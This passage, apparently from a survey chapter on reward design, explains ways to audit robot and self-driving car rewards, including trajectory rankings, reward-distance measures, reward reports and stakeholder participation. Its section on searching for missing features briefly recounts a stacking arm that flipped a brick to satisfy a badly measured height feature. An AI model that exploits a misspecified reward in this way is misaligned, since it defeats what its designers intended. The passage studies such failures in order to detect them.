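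The results also depended on the traffic in the test. The learned planner had almost no collisions among cars that drove as it did, but about ten times as many among cars that followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane position didn't eliminate this difference, so a problem found in testing doesn't necessarily come from the reward.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

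It is often easier for people to say which of two trips they prefer than to put a number on either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues use such judgements to calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to test EARS. Here a person's ranking of trajectories takes the place of the true reward's:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

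The driving example adds a fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Without the gamble, the reward's ranking would match the person's on all three remaining pairs and the coefficient would be 1, although a crash every 55 km would still be acceptable under the reward. The score therefore depends heavily on which trajectories people rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, for example from learners partly trained on different rewards.

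The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people who work on reinforcement learning. Participants repeatedly chose between two rewards for a small grid world in which a learner has to find food and water. They also saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers had generated from the task's own measure of success. With only the rewards and the ranking, participants picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time.

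In a second study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander rather than choose between finished rewards. Six saw the coefficient after every change. Policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The groups were small, and results varied widely within each.

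Both studies tested whether people could find good weights, not whether they could notice a missing feature. In the lander study, the researchers assumed that the eight features were sufficient. A missing feature can lower the coefficient, but only slightly. Suppose a person ranks four coffee trajectories, which gives six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches theirs on five. If the reward reverses the sixth pair, the coefficient is 0.67. If it scores the sixth pair as a tie because the two trajectories have equal feature values, the coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. The tie lowers the coefficient less, even though new weights might correct the reversal but could never break the tie. An engineer should therefore look at the individual pairs as well as the coefficient.

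The coefficient also needs enough data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used it to predict which of two rewards would train the better racing policy, with a vision-language model as the judge. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. The study's human raters agreed with one another on 78.5% of pairs. At that rate, if nobody reports a tie, a reward that copied one rater perfectly would score only 0.785 − 0.215 = 0.57 against another. A low score may therefore mean that people disagree, in which case the designer has to decide whose rankings should count.

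### Measures that need the true reward

Other measures compare two rewards directly, without asking anyone to rank trajectories. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed one called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping, which can make two rewards look different without changing the optimal policies. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions from one state to the next. The distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2], which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

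Suppose the true reward for carrying coffee penalises path length and closeness to a laptop, but the robot's reward penalises only path length. If the two penalties vary independently and by equal amounts once any shaping is removed, the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.71 and the EPIC distance is 0.38. If all the transitions chosen for the comparison come from a room without a laptop, the closeness penalty is always zero and the EPIC distance is 0.

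EPIC can reveal faults that don't show up in a robot's current behaviour. Gleave and colleagues describe a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that puts C second. A robot that can reach A will behave perfectly, but if A becomes unavailable, it will choose C, the person's last choice. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return a robot loses by optimising the wrong reward, as long as the chosen transitions cover what the resulting policies do.

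Later researchers found weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the values may be inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, takes account of how the environment works. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues showed that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies, and proposed a family of measures that put an upper limit on the possible loss for any pair of policies. A middling STARC distance is not reassuring, because *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5.

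These measures are useful for comparing learning methods on a benchmark, where the researchers know the true reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible elsewhere. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods instead, and trusting a result more when several methods reach it. This helps if the methods make different mistakes, but methods that all lack a laptop feature could agree closely and all be wrong.

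### Keeping a record

A written record can help an auditor find out why a designer left a feature out. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document with six sections: basic details of the system, what it should optimise and why, its effects on institutions and people, how it works, how the designers tested it, and how they will maintain it. The designers update the document after deployment and keep a log of what they changed and why.

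Several of the questions directly concern the choice of features. In their answers, the designers explain how they measure each part of the reward and the observations, and when those measurements could be wrong. They also list oversight metrics, which they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain that choice. For the coffee robot, the designers might write that the reward contains no term for noise because the robot has no microphone, and that the owner will ask the neighbours about noise every month.

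Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with reports on a chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control, but these examples can't show how often such reports prevent mistakes. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expresses the hope that the reports will eventually become part of a certification process. Someone would then need to check the answers, because a designer who has never thought about laptops can complete the report honestly without mentioning them.

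### What each method can find

| Method | What someone has to supply | Bad weights | An omission nobody has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on preference order and risk | A few outcomes that people clearly rank | Yes | Only if those outcomes happen to reveal it |
| Check for missing attributes | A list of things that matter | No | No |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Rankings of varied trajectories | Yes | Sometimes, if someone examines the ties and reversals |
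| EPIC, DARD and STARC | The true reward | Yes | No, since the true reward must already include it |
| Reward reports | Careful answers and regular updates | Sometimes | Sometimes, through complaints after deployment |
| Watching the trained robot | Varied tests and attentive observers | Yes | Sometimes, if the harm occurs and someone notices |

Asking people to rank trajectories is the most promising way to find unexpected omissions, because someone can dislike a trajectory before working out why. But if an auditor chooses trajectories only for variety, most pairs will differ in several listed features at once, so a disagreement with people's rankings could come from a wrong weight, a missing feature or both.

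### Searching for outcomes that the features can't separate

The equal-features proof shows that two outcomes with the same feature totals get the same reward, whatever the weights. So if people consistently prefer one, the feature set either lacks something they care about or measures it badly. An auditor could therefore search more directly, by looking for such pairs, without knowing in advance what is missing. This method is inferred from the proof and still needs testing on real robots.

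Knox and colleagues compare two taxi services using an obvious feature for driving progress, the fraction of the route completed. One service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, so no weight on this feature can express the researchers' strong preference for the second.

Suppose the coffee robot's features are path length and average height above the desk. The auditor records 1,000 trajectories in rooms with different objects, and the software divides each feature into ten ranges, giving 100 combinations of length and height. If the trajectories are spread evenly among these combinations, about 5,000 pairs of trajectories have both features in the same range. From these, the software picks pairs with the closest lengths and heights and the largest differences in everything else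 it has recorded, such as object positions and cup angle. Ten people then watch each pair and choose the trajectory they prefer.

The results might look like this:

| What differs within the pair | People's choices | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The cup passes 0.1 m or 0.5 m from the laptop | All ten choose 0.5 m | Distance from the laptop is missing |
| The cup stays upright or tilts | All ten choose upright | The cup's angle is missing |
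| The arm goes left or right across an empty desk | Five choose each | No sign of an omission |
| The cup lands quietly or with a bang, in a silent video | Five choose each | Nothing, because viewers couldn't hear the difference |

The matching can be approximate. Suppose the paths in the first pair differ in length by 1 cm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference requires a difference in return of about 2.2, so length could explain the preference only if its weight were about 220 per metre. A 30 cm detour would then lower the return by 66. If people sometimes accept such detours, length does not explain the preference.

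Some agreement will occur by chance. If ten people choose at random, at least nine will make the same choice about 2% of the time, so an auditor who tests 100 pairs should expect around two false alarms. Showing the flagged pairs to new people will remove most of the false alarms. Opposite preferences can also cancel out. If half the viewers like the cup close to the laptop and half want it far away, the even split looks like indifference. The auditor can detect this by asking each person about several similar pairs, since someone with a real preference will answer consistently.

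After adding distance from the laptop, the auditor repeats the search with that feature held equal as well, which might reveal that people also care about a phone. But matching pairs become rare as the list of features grows. With six features there are a million combinations, and 1,000 evenly spread trajectories would produce only about 0.5 matching pairs on average. The software would then have to construct pairs by taking one trajectory and planning another with the same feature totals but a different route past the objects. A robot that can already plan with its features should be able to do this.

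The search can also expose a badly measured feature. In the stacking experiment of Popov and colleagues, the underside of a brick could be equally high whether the arm lifted the brick or flipped it over. Anyone comparing the two would have preferred the lifted brick. However, nobody had a recording of a flipped brick until the arm learned to flip one, so the auditor should repeat the search with trajectories from the trained robot.

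Even a long search can't prove that a feature set is complete. It can reveal a missing feature only if the recordings include what matters and the viewers recognise it. Strangers watching a video wouldn't know about a hearing aid under the papers on the desk, though its owner would. Damage that builds up over months, such as wear on the table, won't be visible in a ten-second clip.

### An order for the audit

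It makes sense to start an audit with the choices that are hardest to change, because a fault in one of them can make later results meaningless. For example, good weights on a faulty feature will need replacing once someone corrects the feature.

1. Start with the sensors. List the outcomes people care about, including any that the designers rejected as impossible to measure. For each one, set up two situations that differ only in that outcome, and compare what the robot records. If the recordings are the same, the robot needs another sensor, a safety rule that works without one, or a restriction on where people use it.

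2. Check the features. Calculate each one in situations where the right answer is obvious, including odd ones such as an upturned cup. Separate the terms that measure outcomes from those that only guide learning, and look for outcomes that count twice. Then run the equal-features search with people who know the place where the robot will work.

3. Check the weights. Work out how often the reward would accept each serious accident. Ask people to rank trajectories, and include gambles such as a fast trip with a 1% chance of a spill. Calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, then examine each disagreement. If different weights can't resolve one, go back to the features.

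4. Test the learned behaviour. Train policies with more than one algorithm and with networks of different sizes, since Pan and colleagues found that some failures appear only in larger ones. Test them in unfamiliar rooms and report each outcome separately. A clean record can also be less informative than it looks. Even 300 trips without a spill are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a spill rate of nearly 1%.

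5. Monitor the robot after deployment. Track some outcomes that the reward doesn't include, and decide in advance which results will lead to a review and who can stop the robot. Record complaints in people's own words, because sorting them into the existing features would hide a new omission. Repeat the audit from the first step when someone replaces a camera, rearranges the room or gives the robot a new task.

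## Who should choose the features?

The equal-features search can show that a feature is missing, but the result depends on whom the auditor invites to watch. For a coffee robot on one person's desk, the laptop's owner is an obvious choice. A self-driving car affects thousands of people who never chose to use it, and they want different things from it.

### Passengers and cyclists

Knox and colleagues list the groups whose interests a driving reward should serve, including passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. They also list eight attributes for checking a driving reward. One covers only passengers' experience, while another covers everyone outside the car as well as pollution and the climate.

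Suppose a designer includes a feature for passengers' comfort but none for cyclists' comfort. The reward subtracts 1 for each second of delay, 2 for each time the car brakes hard, and a large amount for a collision. The car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Squeezing past at once subtracts nothing, while braking hard and waiting ten seconds for a wider stretch subtracts 12, so the car squeezes past. The collision penalty discourages this only to the extent that a close pass makes a crash more likely, and a cyclist can be badly frightened without being hit.

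The reward has no feature for close passes, so their weight is zero, and nobody at the company has had to justify that. If the feature existed, passengers and cyclists could argue about whether frightening a cyclist should have a weight above 12.

Passengers' comfort is also easier to measure. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate each ride, or checking whether they use the service again. Neither method would cover the cyclist, who isn't a customer. They also propose expressing every outcome in money, which could put a price on the cyclist's fright, perhaps based on what people would pay to avoid it. But richer people can pay more, so this could favour the comfort of those who can afford taxis.

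### What each group can contribute

Engineers know what the sensors can measure and how to turn a vague aim into code. Writing that code is hard even for an aim as familiar as obeying the law. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties, which include fines, time in court and prison, have no common unit, and that the code would need the driving laws of every region. But knowing how to measure comfort doesn't give engineers the authority to decide whose comfort counts. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports a similar argument by Millar about a car approaching a tunnel when a child runs in front of it. Millar thinks the decision should reflect the people involved and should not belong to the engineer or manufacturer. Engineers can't withdraw completely, though, because somebody has to write the formula, and each formula involves further choices.

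Domain experts know about consequences that other people may misjudge. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) asked online participants to compare policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. About half said they worked in healthcare, and the paper warns that the rest may not have known enough to give meaningful preferences. A road-safety researcher might likewise know how often close passes make cyclists fall, but has no special standing to decide how much delay is acceptable to prevent a fall. Experts can still narrow disputes about features, since people who disagree about a feature often disagree about what it causes or predicts.

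Users know their own preferences and live with the results every day. For example, only the person who uses a desk knows that there is a hearing aid under the papers. On a shared road, however, users can make choices that improve their own trip but leave someone else worse off. The case for letting users choose is strongest when the choice mainly affects them, such as how quickly the car accelerates on an empty road.

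Pedestrians, cyclists and residents bear some of the risk even though they aren't passengers, and they may notice things that everyone else misses. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants each added to a map of a public algorithm called Avola and the organisations around it. What they found missing depended on their role. Staff of civil society organisations, for example, concentrated on technical aspects, the instruments for governing algorithms, and ways to complain. Six people are too few to show how general this is, but the result is a reason to invite more than one group. Pedestrians are hard to recruit because there is no list of them, and those who turn up to a meeting may be unusual. They may also care little about a passenger's delay. But manufacturers and passengers are biased too, and they already have a say.

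Public authorities can bind every manufacturer, so a company that protects cyclists doesn't lose customers to a rival whose cars pass too close to them. Authorities also answer to voters, including those who don't own cars. That can be a weakness if they simply follow public opinion. *What should AI see?* warns that building in the majority's moral intuitions may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. An authority can avoid some of this discrimination by protecting certain rights regardless of public opinion. However, it will usually know less than the manufacturer about what the car can measure.

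### How a food charity shared the choice

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that can use it, such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors helped to build, over a year, an algorithm that recommends recipients.

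The participants influenced the list of features, but the researchers made the final selection. In an earlier study, they had asked stakeholders what fair allocation meant. They kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. This left eight features: travel time, the recipient's size, food access, income and poverty in the neighbourhood it serves, the time since its last donation, its number of recent donations, and the type of food. People had also mentioned how fast an organisation could hand out food, but this isn't among the eight. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have hinted at the race, gender or age of the people receiving food and biased the answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own views may have affected how they interpreted what people told them, and planned an online system where participants could comment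 on the features.

The participants had more control over the weights. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and software fitted a weighted sum to the answers. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules, and ten of them preferred the fitted model to the one they had written. How the researchers asked seems to have affected the answers. One staff member prioritised income and poverty when writing rules, but practical matters such as travel time when comparing cases, because the cases reminded her of daily operations.

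For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, each ranking gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, B wins with three points, ahead of A with two and C with one.

Participants also said how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The software split each group's share equally among its members, so each of the three staff had about five times the influence of each of the eight people from recipient organisations.

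The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the staff.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
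| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have been even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, but wouldn't have favoured poorer areas. These results are good, but they come from a simulation, and the charity had not yet used the algorithm to allocate food. They also don't isolate the effect of participation, because Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with staff decisions and random choice, but not with an algorithm whose weights they had set themselves, which might have done as well.

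Everyone interviewed about the charity's algorithm said that letting several groups participate made it seem fairer and increased their trust. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty.

In the planned system, a staff member makes the final choice from twelve recommendations and can consider things that no feature covers. One employee gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches and bakes them into pies. When a self-driving car passes a cyclist, there is no time for a person to review its decision, so its feature list matters more.

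The people who eat the food took no part. They generally knew nothing about how it reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, according to Lee and colleagues. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. The researchers planned to include the clients themselves in a later version.

### Votes on a fixed list

People can vote on every weight and still have no say in which features are weighted. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, found this problem in San Francisco's school system, where families ranked schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy as many preferences as it could. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for them. Families couldn't express that by ranking the existing schools. Rankings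 by families without a car also reflected the lack of school buses, not just their opinions of the schools. The district introduced the system in 2011 and voted to redesign it in 2018.

Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families put weights on factors such as distance from home and language programmes. They add that the community would then need to discuss which factors to offer. They still think voting on preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources.

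The designers of the Moral Machine, an online survey, fixed the factors for a much larger group. The survey showed people a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash and asked whom the car should spare. It had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its researchers published the results. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists the nine factors that respondents could trade off: age, gender, fitness, social status, whether people were obeying the law, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, how many there were, whether they were humans or pets, and whether the car had to swerve. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that the designers left out race and ethnic identity. There were good reasons to leave these out, but the designers made that decision without the respondents.

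According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the survey's researchers, said its purpose was purely descriptive. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) went beyond description, using the answers of about 1.3 million people to build a system that decides such dilemmas by simulated vote. Some of the same researchers also took part in the work with 412 Food Rescue, where the features came from interviews with stakeholders.

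*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes how a car might use the survey's data. The car would score each option by a weighted sum of its attributes, using the population's combined weights, and choose the one with the highest total. Suppose 60% of people put a weight of +1 on sparing the younger person and 40% put a weight of −1. The average is +0.2, so the car spares the younger person whenever two options differ only in age, and the 40% never get their way in these cases.

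In 2017, a German government ethics commission took the opposite approach, adopting a rule against distinguishing crash victims by personal traits such as age or gender. Read plainly, the rule removes age, gender, fitness and social status from the list of nine, regardless of how much weight people would have given them.

The survey is weak evidence for the objection that a small commission overruled millions of people, because it didn't ask them whether age should count at all. Someone who thinks it shouldn't, and so picks at random between an old person and a young one, has no effect on the average. The survey therefore measures how people would use these traits if they had to, not whether they would support a rule that forbids their use. The rule also protects people whom the majority would rather not spare, which averaging survey answers can't do.

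### What the public thinks is fair to use

Researchers can also ask people directly whether a system should use a feature. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people in the United States this question about ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, a program that helps judges decide whom to release on bail. The table shows some of the answers from the 196 who were experienced online survey workers. The remaining answers in each row were neutral.

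| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most of these respondents considered five of the ten features unfair, although none of the ten directly recorded race or gender. The other 380 people, whom the researchers recruited to resemble the US population more closely, ranked the features similarly but agreed with one another less.

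The researchers also asked people to rate eight properties of each feature. People rated whether it is relevant, reliable, private and under the defendant's control. They also rated whether it leads defendants to break their bail conditions, could trap them in a vicious cycle, harms protected groups, or results from belonging to one. Using one person's ratings, a single simple model could predict with about 88% accuracy whether that person would call the feature fair. This suggests that people reason in similar ways but disagree about the features' properties, especially their causes and effects. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes that look moral.

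Another possible explanation is that people who already dislike the use of school grades call them irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness in the same survey barely changed people's ratings of the properties, but people may have had opinions about fairness before anyone asked. A follow-up, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2020), found that political views and personal experience also affect which features people consider fair, so the membership of an oversight board can change its conclusions.

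A similar survey about robots would have to include each feature's purpose. A hospital robot can use walking speed to wait for slow patients or to serve them last. Someone could reasonably approve of the first use and object to the second, so the question "Is it fair to use walking speed?" has no single answer.

### Speaking for people who aren't there

Instead of agreeing on one reward, stakeholders could each have their own. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, propose scoring every combination of situation, action and outcome from 0 to 1 for each stakeholder. A compromise rule then picks the action. With invented scores for the cyclist on the narrow road, the choice of rule decides what the car does:

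| Action | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

A rule that maximises the average makes the car squeeze past. The car waits under maximin, which helps whoever is worst off, and under the Nash bargaining solution, which here maximises the product. Vineis and colleagues tested these two and three other compromise rules. Their software selects whichever rule does best on measures such as accuracy and fairness, but somebody still has to choose those measures and their weights.

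The researchers applied the framework to loans, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as the stakeholders, and to home visits for infants, with a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent. In the loan test, systems that only predicted outcomes tended to be more accurate but less fair. No real stakeholders took part in either test. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves, based on what such people typically want, and added random noise. When they made the loan rewards more self-interested, performance and fairness conflicted more, so the result depends on assumptions about what the stakeholders want. The framework can combine people's views once someone has collected them.

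Other technical work has the same limit. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) studies systems built from models that different people contribute. The paper states that its authors assembled and ran these systems themselves and that it doesn't put collective governance into practice.

Language models make it easy to imagine absent stakeholders in more detail. In EARS, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a model to represent one stakeholder or a group of them. Before building the first prototype, a designer could ask a model to respond as a cyclist, a parent with a pram and a resident who works nights.

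It is harder to show that the model's choices reflect these people's views. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas and measures how far their weights on the nine factors are from the human average. A close match would show that a model weighs these nine factors as people do on average, but not that it would have suggested a tenth factor that people care about. A model can also match the average without matching any one person, as the example of the 60% and the 40% shows.

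Even people who know a group well can misrepresent it. Staff at 412 Food Rescue commonly assumed volunteers would care most about travel time. Some did, but others gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One employee realised she had probably been hearing mainly from volunteers who minded the driving. A language model could have the same bias if people who complain write more than people who don't. Using one also can't build the trust that participants gained from being consulted, and it has no experience of cycling on the road to draw on. It could reasonably be used to draft a first list for real cyclists to correct.

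### Rules about behaviour and rules about features

A public authority can regulate what a robot does without looking at its reward. At the time of Knox and colleagues' study, California required companies to report every collision and how far their self-driving cars travelled per disengagement, which is when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Each of these figures covers only two of the eight attributes, distance travelled and a count of one kind of bad event. The figures can also conflict, because a cautious safety driver who takes over often will prevent some collisions but lower the distance per disengagement. If a car frightens a cyclist while passing, neither figure records it unless the safety driver takes over.

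A rule about behaviour could protect the cyclist directly by requiring cars to leave a minimum gap. Inspectors can measure the gap on any car, including one whose policy is a neural network with no feature list. The manufacturer can still decide how to meet the requirement. But the rule, like a reward, covers only what somebody thought to include.

The German commission's rule is harder to enforce by watching cars, because the crashes it concerns are rare. An inspector would need to simulate many crashes that differ only in the age or gender of the people involved. The inspector would also need to read the feature list, which is quicker and would reveal an explicit term for age, but not a network that responds to grey hair or a slow walk.

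### Dividing the work

These different kinds of knowledge and authority suggest a division of labour in which the public sets limits, affected groups propose features, engineers report what they can't measure, and users adjust the weights. WeBuildAI tried parts of this by having stakeholders suggest features and set weights. The narrow road example is a useful test of the other parts.

Suppose cyclists propose a feature for close passes, a public authority fixes its weight at −20, and passengers may change the weights on delay and hard braking. Waiting scores −12, so the car waits. If a late passenger doubles the weights on delay and hard braking, waiting scores −24 and the car squeezes past. The weight on close passes is still −20, but only the ratio between weights matters, so the passenger has halved its effect. The authority therefore has to limit how far users can change their own weights,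 or require a minimum gap through a rule outside the reward that no weight can override.

The engineers' role also needs a check. When engineers say they can't measure something, they may mean that no sensor exists, or that a suitable one would add €50 to the cost of each car. Lee and colleagues' requirement for reliable data was sensible, but such a rule lets whoever judges reliability veto a feature. Engineers should have to say what it would take to measure each feature they reject, and someone outside the company should be able to challenge the answer.

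Limits can clash with proposals. A wheelchair user might want the car to recognise wheelchairs and wait longer at crossings. A general ban on using personal traits would forbid this, but a narrower ban on using them to choose between crash victims would allow it. Affected groups can also propose features that harm others. Residents of one street might ask for a penalty on driving down it, which would send the traffic past their neighbours. The public authority would have to settle such disputes, and it would need to know the likely effects. San Francisco officials rejected a proposed change to the school priorities after a doctoral student's 2014 simulations showed them that it would make access less equal. Engineers could simulate the effects of proposed driving features in the same way.

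People will stop taking part if nothing comes of their input. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" from repeated consultations without tangible results. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for choosing which projects to fund, offers a model for avoiding this. Before the algorithm runs, a citizens' committee defines categories that affect which projects get money. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget. A cyclist who proposes a feature could likewise get a reply on whether the car now uses it and, if not, why.

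All this takes time and money, and Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm alone when everyone already agrees on how to measure success. A coffee robot in a private home needs much less of this than a car does. Its owner could choose most of the features, within a few public limits such as a maximum speed near people. A housemate or cleaner would still need a way to object, since they share the room with the arm and may have no access to its settings.
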